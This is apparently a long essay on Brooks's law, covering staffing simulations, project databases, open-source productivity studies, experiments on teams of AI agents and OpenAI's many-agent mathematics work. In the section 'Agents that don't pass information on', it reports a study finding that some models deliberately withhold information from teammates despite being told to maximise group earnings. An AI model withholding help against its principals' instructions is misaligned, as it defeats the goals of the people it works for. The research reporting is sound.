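Abdel-Hamid argues that a project's estimate changes its outcome. A tight schedule leads managers to hire more people, and the larger team then spends more time on training and communication. If NASA had begun DE-A with a different estimate, the project would have ended with a different cost and duration. A database of finished projects therefore shows what each job took under one particular plan, which may be far from what the job needed.

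### What a fair test would compare

A fair test needs two groups of projects that are equally late when the decision is made, with about the same amount and kind of work left. The researcher would choose at random which projects get more people, then compare finishing dates and labour costs, and check that both groups delivered the same functions at the same quality. People should also join at different stages in different projects, because Brooks's argument implies that adding them near the end does more harm.

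Total productivity is the right measure of whether adding people delays a project, not productivity per person. *Brooks’ Law*, an entry in an online catalogue of software project problems, lists three signs that adding people has backfired: total productivity stays flat or drops after the newcomers arrive, productivity per person always drops, and people write more messages and comments. Only the first counts much against adding staff. If ten people complete 10 units of work a week and fifteen complete 12, output per person has fallen by a fifth, but the project will still finish sooner if enough weeks remain to make up for the time lost to training. People would probably write more messages even if the new staff helped.

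Researchers can assign managers at random if the project is simulated. Baker (1992), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Software Size Increase*, had graduate students manage a simulated project based on NASA data and choose a staffing level every 40 simulated days. The project grew gradually to 610 tasks by day 100 for one randomly chosen group, and jumped to 610 tasks after the report on day 80 for the other. Baker concluded that making a project's true size more visible significantly improved its schedule. A similar experiment could compare students who are allowed to hire late with students who are not. It would provide evidence about managers, but it couldn't test Brooks's law because the simulator already contains formulas for how newcomers affect a project.

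### Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation

Those formulas come from Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, who built a *system dynamics* model of software development. Such a model tracks quantities like staff, finished work and undiscovered errors, and recalculates each from the others as simulated time passes. Their model, based on interviews with project managers in five organisations, has more than 100 causal links.

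*Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, an appendix on a later adaptation of the model, gives some of the original assumptions. A new hire can complete half a task a day and an experienced person one task. Training newcomers takes up experienced staff's working time, so managers in the model hire no more people than they think the experienced staff can handle. Managers also act on their beliefs about progress, which may be wrong. Early on, they judge progress mainly by how much of the budget they have spent, so their estimates simply follow the plan. Finished work becomes easier to see towards the end of the project.

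Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. The higher cost follows almost directly from the assumptions that newcomers work at half speed and need teaching, since the same job then takes more labour. The result about time is more informative because it depends on how long the project still has to run.

Researchers have checked the model against real projects. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* mentions five case studies, all in organisations that had not taken part in the original interviews. Stephan (1992) compared the model's output with records from DE-A and a second NASA project in *The Use of Statistical Measures to Validate System Dynamics Models*, a thesis that Abdel-Hamid supervised. Stephan used an average error of 10% as the guideline for an acceptable fit and concluded that the comparisons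 increased confidence in the model.

Stephan also cites John Sterman, another system dynamics researcher, who considers a match with history a weak test by itself. The test is especially weak for Brooks's law because DE-A has only one staffing history. A model could reproduce that history almost perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened without the late hires.

The answer also depends heavily on figures that few people have measured. Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* found that the rates at which people leave, arrive and learn the job could raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. Brooks and McConnell disagreed about training time, and neither offered measurements. In a simulation, changing the assumed training time by a similar amount can change whether adding a person helps.

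R. D. Stutzke published a simpler mathematical model in 1994 and reached a similar conclusion. He counted the time that experienced staff spend with newcomers but left out the extra communication in a larger team, which he considered a minor effect. He also tested the model against a real project that fell behind midway, doubled its staff and still met its original date. One success is weak evidence about the average project, but it contradicts a literal reading of the law.

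Brooks welcomed both models in 1995 as careful qualifications of his law, but he objected that neither counted the work of dividing the job again among more people, which he had often found difficult. That work matters in his own example of the project one month behind, where training alone did not cancel the benefit of the two new men.

### How the order of tasks changes the result

Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999), in *Brooks' Law Revisited*, used system dynamics to study work that has to happen in sequence. They too found that adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the project only when the tasks had a certain degree of sequential constraint. They simulated many kinds of task and found that each project has a point before which adding enough people can help. The reference article *Brooks's law* quotes two reasons they gave why adding people may not cause a delay: the schedule may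 be long enough to absorb the newcomers, and the project may not yet have as many people as it can use.

Sequential constraints can make adding people delay a project that it would otherwise speed up. For example, six people with 60 worker-days of work left will finish in 10 days. Two newcomers join, and each needs two days of full-time teaching from an experienced colleague. During those two days only four people work on the project, and they complete 8 worker-days. If all eight can then share the remaining 52, they need another 6.5 days, for a total of 8.5. If the tasks allow only six people to work at once, they need about 8.7 more days, for a total of about 10.7.

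| | Days to finish | Worker-days paid for |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 10 | 60 |
| Two newcomers, and all eight can work | 8.5 | 68 |
| Two newcomers, but only six can work at once | 10.7 | 85 |

The newcomers and their training are the same in both cases, so only the structure of the remaining work determines whether the project finishes a day and a half earlier or most of a day later. Adding them raises the cost in both cases, and raises it more when the project is delayed.

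A simulation will overstate the benefit of hiring if it ignores that some tasks must wait for others. In *Software Process Concurrence*, Madachy points out that a model with only staff and productivity would let an unlimited team finish in almost no time. He proposes drawing a curve for each type of project to show how much work is available at each stage. For a ten-storey building, the curve rises one floor at a time. For the translation of an existing program into another language, nearly all the work is available at once, and only joining the pieces has to wait.

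Most new software lies between these two. Madachy gives the example of a website where employees manage their personnel records, and estimates how much of its design people could complete as the requirements become definite.

| Requirements settled | Design work available |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11% |
| 55% | 26% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 89% |

When just over half the requirements are settled, only a quarter of the design is ready to work on. If the existing designers can keep up with that quarter, new designers have to wait. A project that starts from a ready-made architecture for personnel systems has about 50% more design work available when 60% of the requirements are settled, so it could use more people at that point.

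These percentages are estimates for a made-up project, though Madachy notes that a researcher can collect such estimates from the people doing the work. Collecting them would be useful before adding staff to a real project. It would also make simulations easier to judge, because the shape of the curve can determine whether Brooks's law holds in them.

### A simulated team of eight

In *Sociology in Software Engineering*, Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004) simulated a small project, the kind they thought a programmer was more likely to encounter than another Operating System/360. In the simulation, eight developers have 90 person-months of work, which would take them about 12 months according to standard estimation tools. New hires work at 50% of capacity at first, 75% after two months and 95% after another four. Each developer loses 10% of the week to personal matters. Developers also spend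 an hour a week with each colleague whose work affects theirs, but only 18 of the 28 possible pairs need to talk. A tenth of all finished work has to be redone.

The simulated project takes just over 24 months. In one run, the manager sees the problem in month eight and decides to hire four more people, a 50% increase. They start in month ten, and the project finishes only slightly earlier. If the manager sets out to double the team instead, it finishes another month earlier. Caulfield and colleagues suggest rewording Brooks's law to state that adding developers may not make a late project later, but will help only marginally.

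There is good reason not to rely on this result. The model includes conversations, differences in experience and personal time, but it does not separately count the hours that experienced developers spend teaching. Teaching is one of the main reasons Brooks expected late additions to cause a delay, so the model was less likely to show one.

The marginal gain is also hard to reconcile with the stated assumptions. If the four newcomers spend about as much of the week working as their colleagues do, they should complete about 21 person-months of work by month 19, which would take the original team roughly five months. Resignations and extra conversations would reduce the benefit, but by a simple calculation the newcomers should still save several months.

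The schedule is probably long because the simulation counts some losses twice, rather than because of poor management. An estimation tool based on real projects already allows for ordinary meetings, inexperience and distraction, because the developers on those projects had them too. The simulation seems to subtract these losses again, and after all its deductions the eight developers do the work of about 4.7 fully productive people. The second subtraction alone would turn a 12-month project into one of nearly two years.

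### Large teams are a different question

Most comparisons of real projects are based on team size. They can show whether large teams finish sooner than small ones, but they don't distinguish between a team that had 40 people from the first day and one that averaged 40 because its manager added people after the project fell behind.

Kate Armel and Donald Beckett of QSM, which sells estimation tools, made such a comparison in Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*. They took large information technology projects from the previous ten years in QSM's database and plotted each one's average staff against its amount of new and changed code. Among projects above 100,000 lines of code, a distinct group had exceptionally large staffs.

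Heavily staffed projects of up to 100,000 lines of code took the average time or less. For larger systems the advantage disappeared, and a very large team at best kept the schedule within the normal range. Heavily staffed projects also had more defects per line than average, and the gap widened with project size. They cost about three times as much as the average project at 50,000 lines and almost eight times as much at a million.

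If a project costs eight times as much as usual and takes about the usual time, its team must be roughly eight times as large. If the work were perfectly divisible, that team would have finished in an eighth of the usual time. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of project that are given such large teams. A manager might assign far more people than usual because the system is unusually complicated or because the customer keeps changing it, and either would also raise the number of defects. Matching projects by lines of code doesn't remove these differences.

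Armel and Beckett describe their findings inconsistently. In one place they tell readers who answered "later" that they were right, but in the conclusion they write that it is hard to tell, and that projects with large teams on the whole did not take notably longer than average. QSM repeats the more cautious conclusion on its website, and the data fit that conclusion better. The company has a commercial interest in persuading managers to plan carefully with measurements rather than hire more people when a project is in trouble, though that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

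The figures are indirect evidence about late additions. If very large teams save no time on big systems, a manager who adds people to an already very large team probably shouldn't expect to save much time. The figures are weaker evidence about a small team that falls behind, because heavily staffed projects of up to 100,000 lines took no longer than average. They also don't separate projects that planned for a large team from those that grew into one after falling behind schedule. Armel and Beckett suspect that some of the heavily staffed projects had little choice but to use so many people.

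Lateness is also too common to set a group of projects apart. In another QSM study that Armel and Beckett cite, projects of more than 50,000 lines of code had only a 19% chance of meeting their planned schedule. A comparison of late projects with the rest would therefore put about four in five large projects in the late group.

### The dispute over open-source projects

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and help improve, looks like an exception to Brooks's law. Caulfield and colleagues mention that Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer on open source, thinks the law fails completely in large distributed projects such as the Linux operating system. Thousands of people can contribute to such a project without a manager assigning them work, and the records of who changed what are public.

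Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions from such records. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than the number of active developers. In a typical project, output was proportional to that number raised to the power 4/3, so twice as many active developers produced about 2.5 times as much. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that output per person fell as teams grew.

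They disagree largely because they measured output and team size differently. Sornette and his co-authors counted *commits*, the batches of changes that developers submit, and compared them with the number of developers active in the same short period. Scholtes and his co-authors measured how much text each commit changed in the code, and counted people as team members over a much longer period. Splitting the same work into smaller commits raises Sornette's measure of output but not Scholtes's.

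The short period causes another problem, because an approaching release can bring out more of a project's existing contributors and make each of them busier. In a project with 20 regular contributors, for example, four might submit one commit each in a quiet week, and 16 might submit three each in the week before a release. The number of active developers rises fourfold and the number of commits twelvefold, so output seems to grow much faster than the team, even though nobody has joined and there is no sign that the developers made one another more productive.

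Counting members over a long period avoids this but can create the opposite impression. Suppose ten core developers each make 10 changes a month, and the project then attracts 90 people who each make one. Monthly output rises from 100 changes to 190, while the average per member falls from 10 to 1.9, even though no core developer has slowed down.

Scholtes and his co-authors have some evidence that the need to coordinate reduces productivity. They examined which developers edited the same code, and found that productivity fell more in projects where these connections multiplied faster as the team grew. The pairwise model of communication would predict this result, which also fits Parnas's argument for keeping modules separate. This pattern makes their finding that productivity falls as teams grow more convincing than the average alone would.

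Neither study tests Brooks's law about late projects. Many open-source projects have no fixed deadline to miss, and volunteers who find the code too hard to learn can leave without taking much of anyone's time. Total output can also rise while output per person falls, as in the example of the popular project. Raymond may therefore be right that Linux gained from having so many contributors, even if the average contributor accomplished less than they would have in a small team.

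### Which parts of the law hold up

The best-supported claim is that adding people late raises a project's cost. Both Brooks and his critics accept that newcomers need some training, and each one adds to the payroll. The size of the increase is much less certain. QSM's multiples of three to eight apply to heavily staffed projects as a whole, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of adding two people in month ten.

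Stutzke's project is a counterexample to Brooks's law as a universal rule about time. But Brooks called his own wording an outrageous oversimplification, so such exceptions hardly refute his fuller argument.

Brooks's law is much more plausible if it is limited to people who join near the end of a project, when few tasks are available and experienced staff have to teach them. Hsia and colleagues, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, and Stutzke all reached results consistent with this narrower claim. But their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate sets of measurements would be, because they based their models on much of the same reasoning. A simulation will almost inevitably show a delay if newcomers take up their colleagues' time and have few weeks left to make up for it. It is still unknown how many real late projects are in that position when their managers ask for help.

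Managers could reasonably use Brooks's law as a warning that enlarging a team by half will save much less than a third of the remaining time. Before using it to refuse help, they should estimate how much work is left and how much of it a newcomer could take over. As McConnell argued, the team's own estimate of the remaining work may be far too low.

A large software company could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty with a randomized experiment. Whenever the manager of a late project asked for more people, an independent reviewer would estimate how much work remained and how much of it could be done in parallel. The company would then choose at random which projects got staff from a common pool, and would keep the required features fixed or at least record what each team dropped. Comparing the effects of added staff at different project stages would show when adding people begins to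 cause delays, and comparing them across projects with different shares of parallel work would show how much sequential work matters.

The main obstacle to such a study is the number of projects it would need. If finishing times among similar late projects have a standard deviation of half the remaining schedule, the study would need about 390 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Detecting a 30% difference would take 44 in each group, which a single company might manage over several years. The study would exclude projects whose managers never asked for help, but this matters little because Brooks's law is a warning to managers who want more people.

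## Do teams of AI agents pay coordination costs?

A company would need years to collect enough late projects for a randomized experiment with people. Researchers can give the same job to teams of AI agents of different sizes hundreds of times, starting from the same point each time. Several groups have done this since late 2025. Some timed the teams, others counted correct answers, and one counted tokens. A team can do well on one measure and badly on another.

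### When a program divides the work

Mieczkowski and colleagues timed teams of one to five agents on sets of twenty small programming tasks. Each task was to write one Python function in its own file, and each set formed a library for arithmetic, analysing sales data or drawing graphics. All agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

The researchers varied how much of the work could be divided by putting 2, 10 or 16 of the twenty functions in a chain. No agent could start a function in the chain until the previous one was complete. The other functions were independent. If all twenty take equally long, the chain makes up 10%, 50% or 80% of the work. The table gives the speedups this implies for five agents.

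| Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Speedup from Amdahl's formula | Limit from the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Mieczkowski and colleagues treat the values from Amdahl's formula as upper bounds, but a team of five agents could exceed them by having one agent work on the chain while the other four write the independent functions. With a chain of 10, this makes the team up to twice as fast as one agent.

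In the first experiment, a program assigned every function before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. The speedups followed the predicted order, with the largest gains on the most divisible jobs and almost none on jobs with a chain of 16. The median speedup on the most divisible jobs was 2.19, significantly below the values from Amdahl's formula. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

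Part of the loss came from agents working at uneven speeds. They worked in rounds, and in a typical round the slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than the average one. The gap was 3.91 seconds on jobs with a chain of 10 and 1.73 seconds on the most divisible jobs.

Extra agents saved little time on the jobs with a chain of 16. On average, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speedup of 1.13. Idle agents often kept writing messages. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and an idle agent congratulated its teammate on each completed function.

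### When agents divide the work themselves

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and could discuss who would do what. Across all jobs and team sizes, the median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work. A speedup of 0.88 means the team took about 14% longer than one agent would have alone. Self-organised teams also had a median of 19 failed tests while working, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work.

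Mieczkowski and colleagues traced the failed tests to three kinds of conflict. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had written in an earlier round, or attempted functions before the ones they depended on were ready. The teams also sent many more messages, and the number rose with team size. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

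These figures probably make the self-organised teams look better than they were, because the reported completion times leave out failed attempts. If a team failed to complete all twenty functions within a set number of rounds, the researchers discarded the run and tried again, up to two more times. Only self-organised teams needed these reruns. Each model had 225 trials, with five repetitions of every combination. GPT-5.2 needed 60 reruns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 26 and Gemini 3 Flash needed 5.

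When agents chose freely, a fast one could pick up work that a slow one hadn't started, which cut the typical gap between the slowest and the average agent from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds. This saved far less time than the conflicts and discussions took.

Both kinds of team started with preparation that a real project would have to do itself. Before timing began, the researchers had split each library into functions, written exact specifications and listed every dependency. The self-organised agents only had to decide who would write which function, and even this made the typical team slower than a single agent.

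### A fixed budget for one agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured correct answers rather than time. They gave a single agent and a small team the same overall budget for reasoning and compared how many tasks each solved. The teams had three working agents, organised in one of four ways:

- The agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together.
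- A lead agent handed out the work and combined the results.
- The agents debated with one another as equals.
- A lead agent directed the work, and the agents could also talk among themselves.

The first version of the study covered four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and a later version added two on programming and computer administration. The table shows a single agent's average score and how much the worst and best kinds of team changed it.

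| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench | Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |

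The gains and losses nearly cancel out, for an average change of −0.3%. The last two rows are based on only 20 tasks each, so the small differences there mean little.

Financial questions gained the most from teams because they divide well. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to checking the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the last job was necessary. The team then used part of its budget on messages about these jobs.

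Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable finding: teams help less when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. That can't fully explain why teams did worse on PlanCraft, because single agents did even better on WorkBench, where most teams roughly matched them. The fixed order of PlanCraft's steps probably explains much of the difference.

The fixed budget also makes this test harsher than Brooks's situation, because a manager who adds two people to a project doesn't cut everyone's working hours to a third. Kim and Liu (2026) attribute the losses on sequential tasks partly to communication that left too little of the budget for the task itself, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research blog. A team with three times the budget might have lost less, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would have finished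 sooner.

Kim and Liu also report that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. This is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The failure rate rose much less, from 53% of tasks for single agents to 63% for the separate agents, a factor of 1.2.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of reasoning turns grows roughly as the number of agents raised to the power 1.72, close to the exponent of 2 that Brooks's pairwise model implies for large teams. But the estimate covers teams of at most four agents, and teams of different sizes were also organised differently, so the exponent partly reflects organisation. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash was most accurate with seven. Teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that debated as equals peaked with fewer agents.

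### Information spread across the team

In a large project no worker can read everything, so the team has to combine what its members know. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each agent a slice of the data and asking for an answer that depended on all of it. The study used three open-weight models, teams of 2 to 100 agents, and thirty problems at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, one agent can collect everyone's partial results, as in finding the largest number. At the middle level, agents mainly need results from their neighbours, as in computing a running total. At the hardest level, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting one long list.

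For comparison, a single agent received all the data. The table shows the results for the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives the single agent's percentage of correct answers, then the team's, and in brackets the share of the single agent's performance that the team lost.

| Agents in the team | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97, 82 (15%) | 90, 62 (31%) | 80, 41 (49%) |
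| 10 | 77, 51 (33%) | 73, 22 (70%) | 60, 9 (85%) |
| 50 | 33, 18 (46%) | 30, 6 (80%) | 27, 0 (100%) |
| 100 | 20, 10 (50%) | 13, 5 (62%) | 10, 0 (100%) |

The single agent scores lower in the later rows of the table because the total amount of data grew with the team, while each team member's share stayed about the same. The percentages in brackets allow for this, though those for 100 agents are based on few correct answers. The comparison also favours the single agent, since all the data fitted into its context. If the data did not fit, a team might be the only option.

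Communication in these experiments did not grow much faster than the team, although Brooks's pairwise model predicts that it would. In teams of ten, agents running another of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, each sent an average of 1.19 messages to each teammate, or about 11 in total. At that rate, each agent in a team of 100 would have sent about 118 messages, but each actually sent about 14. The agents limited communication by never messaging most of their teammates, but no team of 50 or 100 got anything right on the hardest problems.

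Liu and colleagues found that in 37% of the runs they classified, agents answered before they had enough information. One agent had heard from only 28 of 100 agents when it submitted 208 as its answer. The correct answer was 114. In 30% of runs, the agents communicated but reached different answers. In 29%, agents had received all the data they needed but still calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

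Even two agents lose accuracy when they split a task, though they can easily tell each other everything. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested eleven models on 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. A single agent saw the whole puzzle, while paired agents each saw only part of it and had to talk to each other. Pairs scored about 28% lower on average. The weakest models lost roughly half their score, and the strongest lost much less.

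In a further test, one agent received the same two partial views and had to merge them by itself. It kept 93 to 99% of its full score, so most of the loss must come from the conversation rather than from the difficulty of combining the views. In one maze puzzle, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list, and the two agreed on a route based on walls that didn't exist.

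Sun and colleagues then added four rules to the agents' instructions. Agents had to give a source for each claim, ask their partner at least one specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a proposed answer before accepting it. The rules recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. Conversations averaged 15.9 turns instead of 18.2, though the messages were longer. A good part of the loss in this experiment therefore came from poor communication that better instructions could correct.

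### Agents that don't pass information on

Current models don't always help each other, even when they lose nothing by helping, though Sotala thought designers could build minds that lack self-interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten agents running the same model in a simple game. To complete a task, an agent needed pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total earnings.

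A simple program that requests every missing piece and answers every request completes about 204 tasks in twenty rounds. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, or 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program sent information on behalf of the o3 agents, the agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they knew how to request pieces and complete tasks. When a program made the requests and the agents had to send the information, they reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models deliberately withhold information. They also found that agents reasoned explicitly about withholding in their private notes, though they caution that this reasoning may justify a choice after the fact rather than cause it.

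The results for o3-mini fit this explanation less well. In the ordinary game its agents answered 95% of requests. When a program made all the requests, output dropped from 50% of the maximum to 17%. Reluctance to share can't easily explain this drop. Perhaps the program sent more requests than the agents could keep track of, in which case some of the apparent withholding is overload.

Different models needed different remedies. Models that handled the game badly roughly doubled their output when they were explicitly told to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks immediately. A small bonus for sending information helped those that had kept it to themselves. All the teams had ten members, so the experiment can't show whether the problem grows with team size.

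### The lowest token use per agent

Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model. As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell and then rose. It was lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other.

Eight is not necessarily the best team size. Total token use rose with every increase in team size and was lowest for a single agent. Tokens per agent can fall simply because the total is divided among more agents. Adding a second agent that did nothing and used no tokens would halve the average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens per agent measure neither speed nor software quality.

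Their curve resembles Brooks's fourth curve. In the pairwise model, tokens per agent would be proportional to completion time if every token took equally long to write, the agents shared the writing evenly and nobody waited. Under those assumptions, a low point at eight agents would mean that each pair spends about 1/32 as many tokens on coordination as the job itself requires. But the teams worked in fixed roles such as architect and engineer, so some agents had to wait for others, and the fastest team could have been a different size.

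### Old and new ways for a team to fail

The experiments contain several kinds of failure that Brooks described, along with a few that he didn't expect.

Waiting is the most familiar coordination cost. An agent that can't start until an earlier function is finished is in the same position as the 150 programmers who would have had to wait for Brooks's architects. But idle agents keep writing. In one run by Mieczkowski and colleagues, a Claude agent sent the same message about being blocked in 13 consecutive rounds. Teammates have to read such messages, which use up room in their contexts.

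Overwriting also fits Brooks's account, because repairing conflicts is part of the extra work that coordination requires. Parnas's remedy was to give each programmer a separate module, and in this experiment every function already had its own file. Agents still overwrote one another's work because nothing reserved a file for one agent until its function was done. Assigning the functions in advance eliminated the overwriting.

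Duplicated work may be a bigger problem for AI agents than for people. In one self-organised team of three, all the agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to use three. People also duplicate work, but their different skills and preferences help steer them towards different tasks. Copies of one model that read the same list of tasks at the same moment are more likely to make the same choice. Mixing models might reduce this, although Kim and colleagues found little benefit when they tried it on web research. Teams that combined strong and weak models under a lead scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model, but this is better evidence about adding weak members than about mixing models of similar ability.

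Of the coordination problems, failure to combine information is the least like what Brooks counted. He counted the time people spend communicating and assumed that they would then know what they needed to know. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some agents had all the data and still gave wrong answers, and others stopped asking too early. These failures caused mistakes rather than lost time. In a real project, a team of agents might produce a first version quickly and then need a long time to repair it, much as inconsistent specifications prolonged the debugging of Brooks's system.

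Brooks assumed that colleagues want to help and that helping takes up their time, so his law doesn't cover workers who withhold information they could share at no loss to themselves.

No time went to training newcomers in these experiments, because all the agents started together with the same instructions. Nobody added agents to a job that was already late, so the experiments don't test Brooks's law itself. The closest evidence comes from Li, Li and colleagues, because their helpers joined after the main agent had begun work. They found that coding agents usually took longer when they could start parallel helpers.

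### Stronger models and longer jobs

Newer models have since surpassed every model in these experiments, and it is unclear how much of the loss from coordination will disappear as models improve. Sun and colleagues found that the loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as models' general ability increased. On puzzles such as scheduling, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent alone. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between general ability and success at sharing information, though they compared only eight models. The two findings are compatible, because a model that can hold a careful conversation may still be unwilling to answer requests.

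Newer models can also gain more from teamwork. When Kim and colleagues tested three later models on web research, the best kind of team beat a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2, 39% with Gemini 3 Pro and 41% with Gemini 3 Flash. With the older models, the best kind of team had beaten a single agent by 9% on average.

The same test gives reason to doubt firm rules about which kind of team to use. Kim and colleagues had fitted a formula that correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they held back from the original data. For all three newer models, it predicted that the team with both a lead agent and free discussion would do best, but a simpler arrangement did better each time. The formula also explained 37% of the variation in scores once the study covered six benchmarks, down from the 51% that Kim and Liu reported for four.

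The agents in these experiments were general-purpose models working from written instructions. Epoch AI expected companies to train agents as a team for their tasks, but none of the experimenters did this. If a few added rules can recover more than a third of a pair's losses, training could plausibly recover more. It would help most with duplicated work, careless conversation and withheld information. But a trained team would still have to wait for each function in a chain of 16.

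The jobs in the experiments by Kim and colleagues were also very short, averaging about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, or a few thousand words. At that length, even a brief discussion uses a large share of the tokens. Longer jobs could reduce this overhead, as larger problems did on the Sandia machine. Under the pairwise model's square-root rule, a job a hundred times as long would support a team ten times as large.

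That holds only if the agents don't need to coordinate more on a longer job. Real projects usually come without a complete list of dependencies, and agents that discover new ones have to revise their plans and tell the others. If the time each pair spends on coordination grows in proportion to the job, the best team size doesn't depend on the job's length.

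## What still takes time when thousands of agents are used

No team in the coordination experiments had more than 100 agents. In 2026 OpenAI used far more on open problems in mathematics. In October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems, which show how much many instances can produce. It had given the model about 4,000 separate problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A month earlier, about 10,000 agents had worked together on one problem and solved it in 88 hours. That proof bears on how soon many agents can deliver one particular result.

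### 4,000 separate problems

Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimates each October result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. If every attempt took three hours, including those that failed, one instance would need 12,000 hours, or more than 16 months, to work through the list. With 4,000 instances, the whole list would take three hours, but each problem would still take three hours.

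The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. The attempts were separate, like work on the publisher's ten unrelated volumes, so failure on the other 91% didn't delay anything.

### 10,000 agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

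OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company split the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

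OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas. It had about 10,000 members, and OpenAI doesn't say how they divided the work.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes can't have followed Brooks's pairwise model. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, but they sent only 2.7 million messages. Even if every message had passed between a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would never have exchanged one. Many agents may have read the same message, though, so the number sent doesn't measure how much work went into communication.

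Some steps had to happen in order, because agents couldn't build on the Euler solution until it existed. If the Euler group started at the same time as the rest, its work took the first 50 of the 88 hours before the proof was found, and the enlarged team had at most 38 hours to use the solution. Another model then needed 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If nobody could shorten those 17 hours, finding the proof instantly would have made the whole 105-hour job only about six times as fast.

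The speedup from using 10,000 agents is unknown, because nobody knows how long one agent, or 100, would have taken. Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives about a century of work, but it doesn't show how much sooner they finished than a smaller team would have. A team of 100 might have needed another day or another year, or might never have found the proof. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of its model during the run, so some of the speed may have come from better agents rather than more of them. This is also a favourable case, because OpenAI committed its full resources to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result had made the problem look promising.

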